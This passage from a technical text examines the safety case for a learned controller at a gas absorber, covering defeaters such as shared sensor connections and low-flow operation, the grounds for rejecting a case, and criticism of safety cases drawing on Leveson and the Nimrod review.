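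This argument needs no evidence about how the policy makes decisions. The stop would leave little to optimise and make a high level hard to correct, so it suits only a trial, which would still give the team plant data to support the full case.

The fragment covers one hazard. Hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas needs its own top goal, which the limit on the drain valve does not support.

### Attacking the argument with defeaters

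A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. The team should write each defeater beside the part of the argument it challenges, then answer it, change the design or mark it as unresolved. The current version of GSN has symbols for defeaters.

#### A shared sensor connection

The control and SIS level sensors are separate devices, but if both connect to the absorber through the same short pipe, deposits that plug the pipe would freeze both readings. The controller could then drain the vessel without triggering the alarm or the SIS.

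If this happens once in 100 years, only the relief valve remains, and the drum bursts 0.0001 times a year. That is ten times the target, and proof tests of the individual devices might never reveal the fault. The plant needs a second connection, preferably with a different type of sensor; more testing of the policy would not help.

#### A faster controller

A reviewer might object that the learned controller can drain the absorber faster than the old one, so the SIS may be too slow. The worst case is a stopped pump and a fully open drain valve. If the shutdown valve takes 20 seconds to close, 0.7 cubic metres of solvent remain and the protection goal is still met. The goal would not be met if the valve took 26 seconds, so the team can write that limit into the proof test.

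The same objection weakens the operator goal more. If an engineer later relaxed the drain valve's limit from 54 to 60 per cent because the controller had performed well, the SIS would have to act about 0.36 times a year, and the drum would burst nearly twice as often as the target allows. The context in the safety case should therefore be a setting that plant staff cannot change without a new review.

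#### An untested operating mode

The context excludes startup and shutdown but not low gas flow during ordinary production, when only 1 cubic metre of solvent a minute enters the absorber. With the valve 54 per cent open, the level would fall from the alarm to the trip in just over three minutes. By the earlier estimate of response times, the operator would act too late about 90 per cent of the time.

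Better test results at low flow would not give the operator more time. The automatic handover considered earlier for version 15 would be a more convincing answer. Writing "normal flow only" in the safety case would not be enough if nothing in the plant enforced it.

### Grounds for rejection

A reviewer does not have to prove that the controller is dangerous. Any of these findings would be enough to send the absorber's case back:

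- The case does not identify the model version, its inputs, its authority and the conditions in which it may run.
- The authors count a safeguard that shares a sensor, valve, computer or network with the controller, without analysing the shared failure.
- They claim a lower failure rate than the operating hours support, or treat simulated hours as plant hours.
- They assume that the trained software never fails.
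- They credit operators without measured response times or an override that works when the controller's computer has crashed.
- The results are averages that hide poor performance in a dangerous situation.
- Nobody has tested the fallback against the disturbances that would trigger it.
- The supplier can change the model without the plant's approval.
- The case contains no serious defeaters, or the authors dismissed them without evidence.
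- Nobody has stated what would make the plant switch the controller off, such as two SIS demands in a year.

An attractive efficiency result should not compensate for any of these problems. Some are easy to correct, and a reviewer can allow a limited trial while the team fixes them. But if the problem is a shared sensor connection, the plant would have to change the equipment before anybody relied on the argument.

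### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, made the best-known criticism in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. At the absorber, a team that needs 29 successful exercises might run 31, discard two failures because the operators were "not properly briefed", and report a perfect record.

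A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved. When a learned policy replaces a conventional control loop with a long record, people could likewise assume that the policy is safe because of that record.

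The Haddon-Cave review wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people close to the system write them, and call them "risk cases". Supporters also point to defeaters and independent reviewers as remedies for confirmation bias. Both help only if the critics have time, access to the raw results and the authority to stop the project. A supplier's employee provides little challenge by writing three mild objections and answering them all.

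Another reply is that the alternatives have similar weaknesses. An engineer can fill in a HAZOP worksheet or a compliance checklist without thinking, and the prescriptive rules before Piper Alpha let dangerous practices go unexamined. This is fair, but it does not show that safety cases perform better.

There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments in 2006 and found faulty reasoning in them, which supports the critics but does not show how often the faults matter. A 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill drew on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. These sources can explain why a safety case might help, but they cannot show how many accidents one prevents.

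It is also hard to tell from North Sea accident statistics whether safety cases improve safety, because after Piper Alpha the UK changed its regulator, its regulations and much of its equipment at around the same time. A trial could give two groups of reviewers the same controller with planted faults, provide one group with a structured argument and the other with ordinary reports, and count how many faults each group found.

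Until better evidence exists, a structured argument seems worth writing mainly because critics can challenge its specific claims. At the absorber, comparing the context with the operator goal revealed the low-flow problem, though neither statement looked wrong by itself.

The published accounts of the best-known deployments, the learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, do not contain a complete safety case that another team could copy. Complete cases may exist inside the companies, since operators and regulators do not routinely publish them. An operator could publish one with the security details removed, and outsiders could still check the structure of the argument, the assumed demand rate and the defeaters that its authors could not answer.
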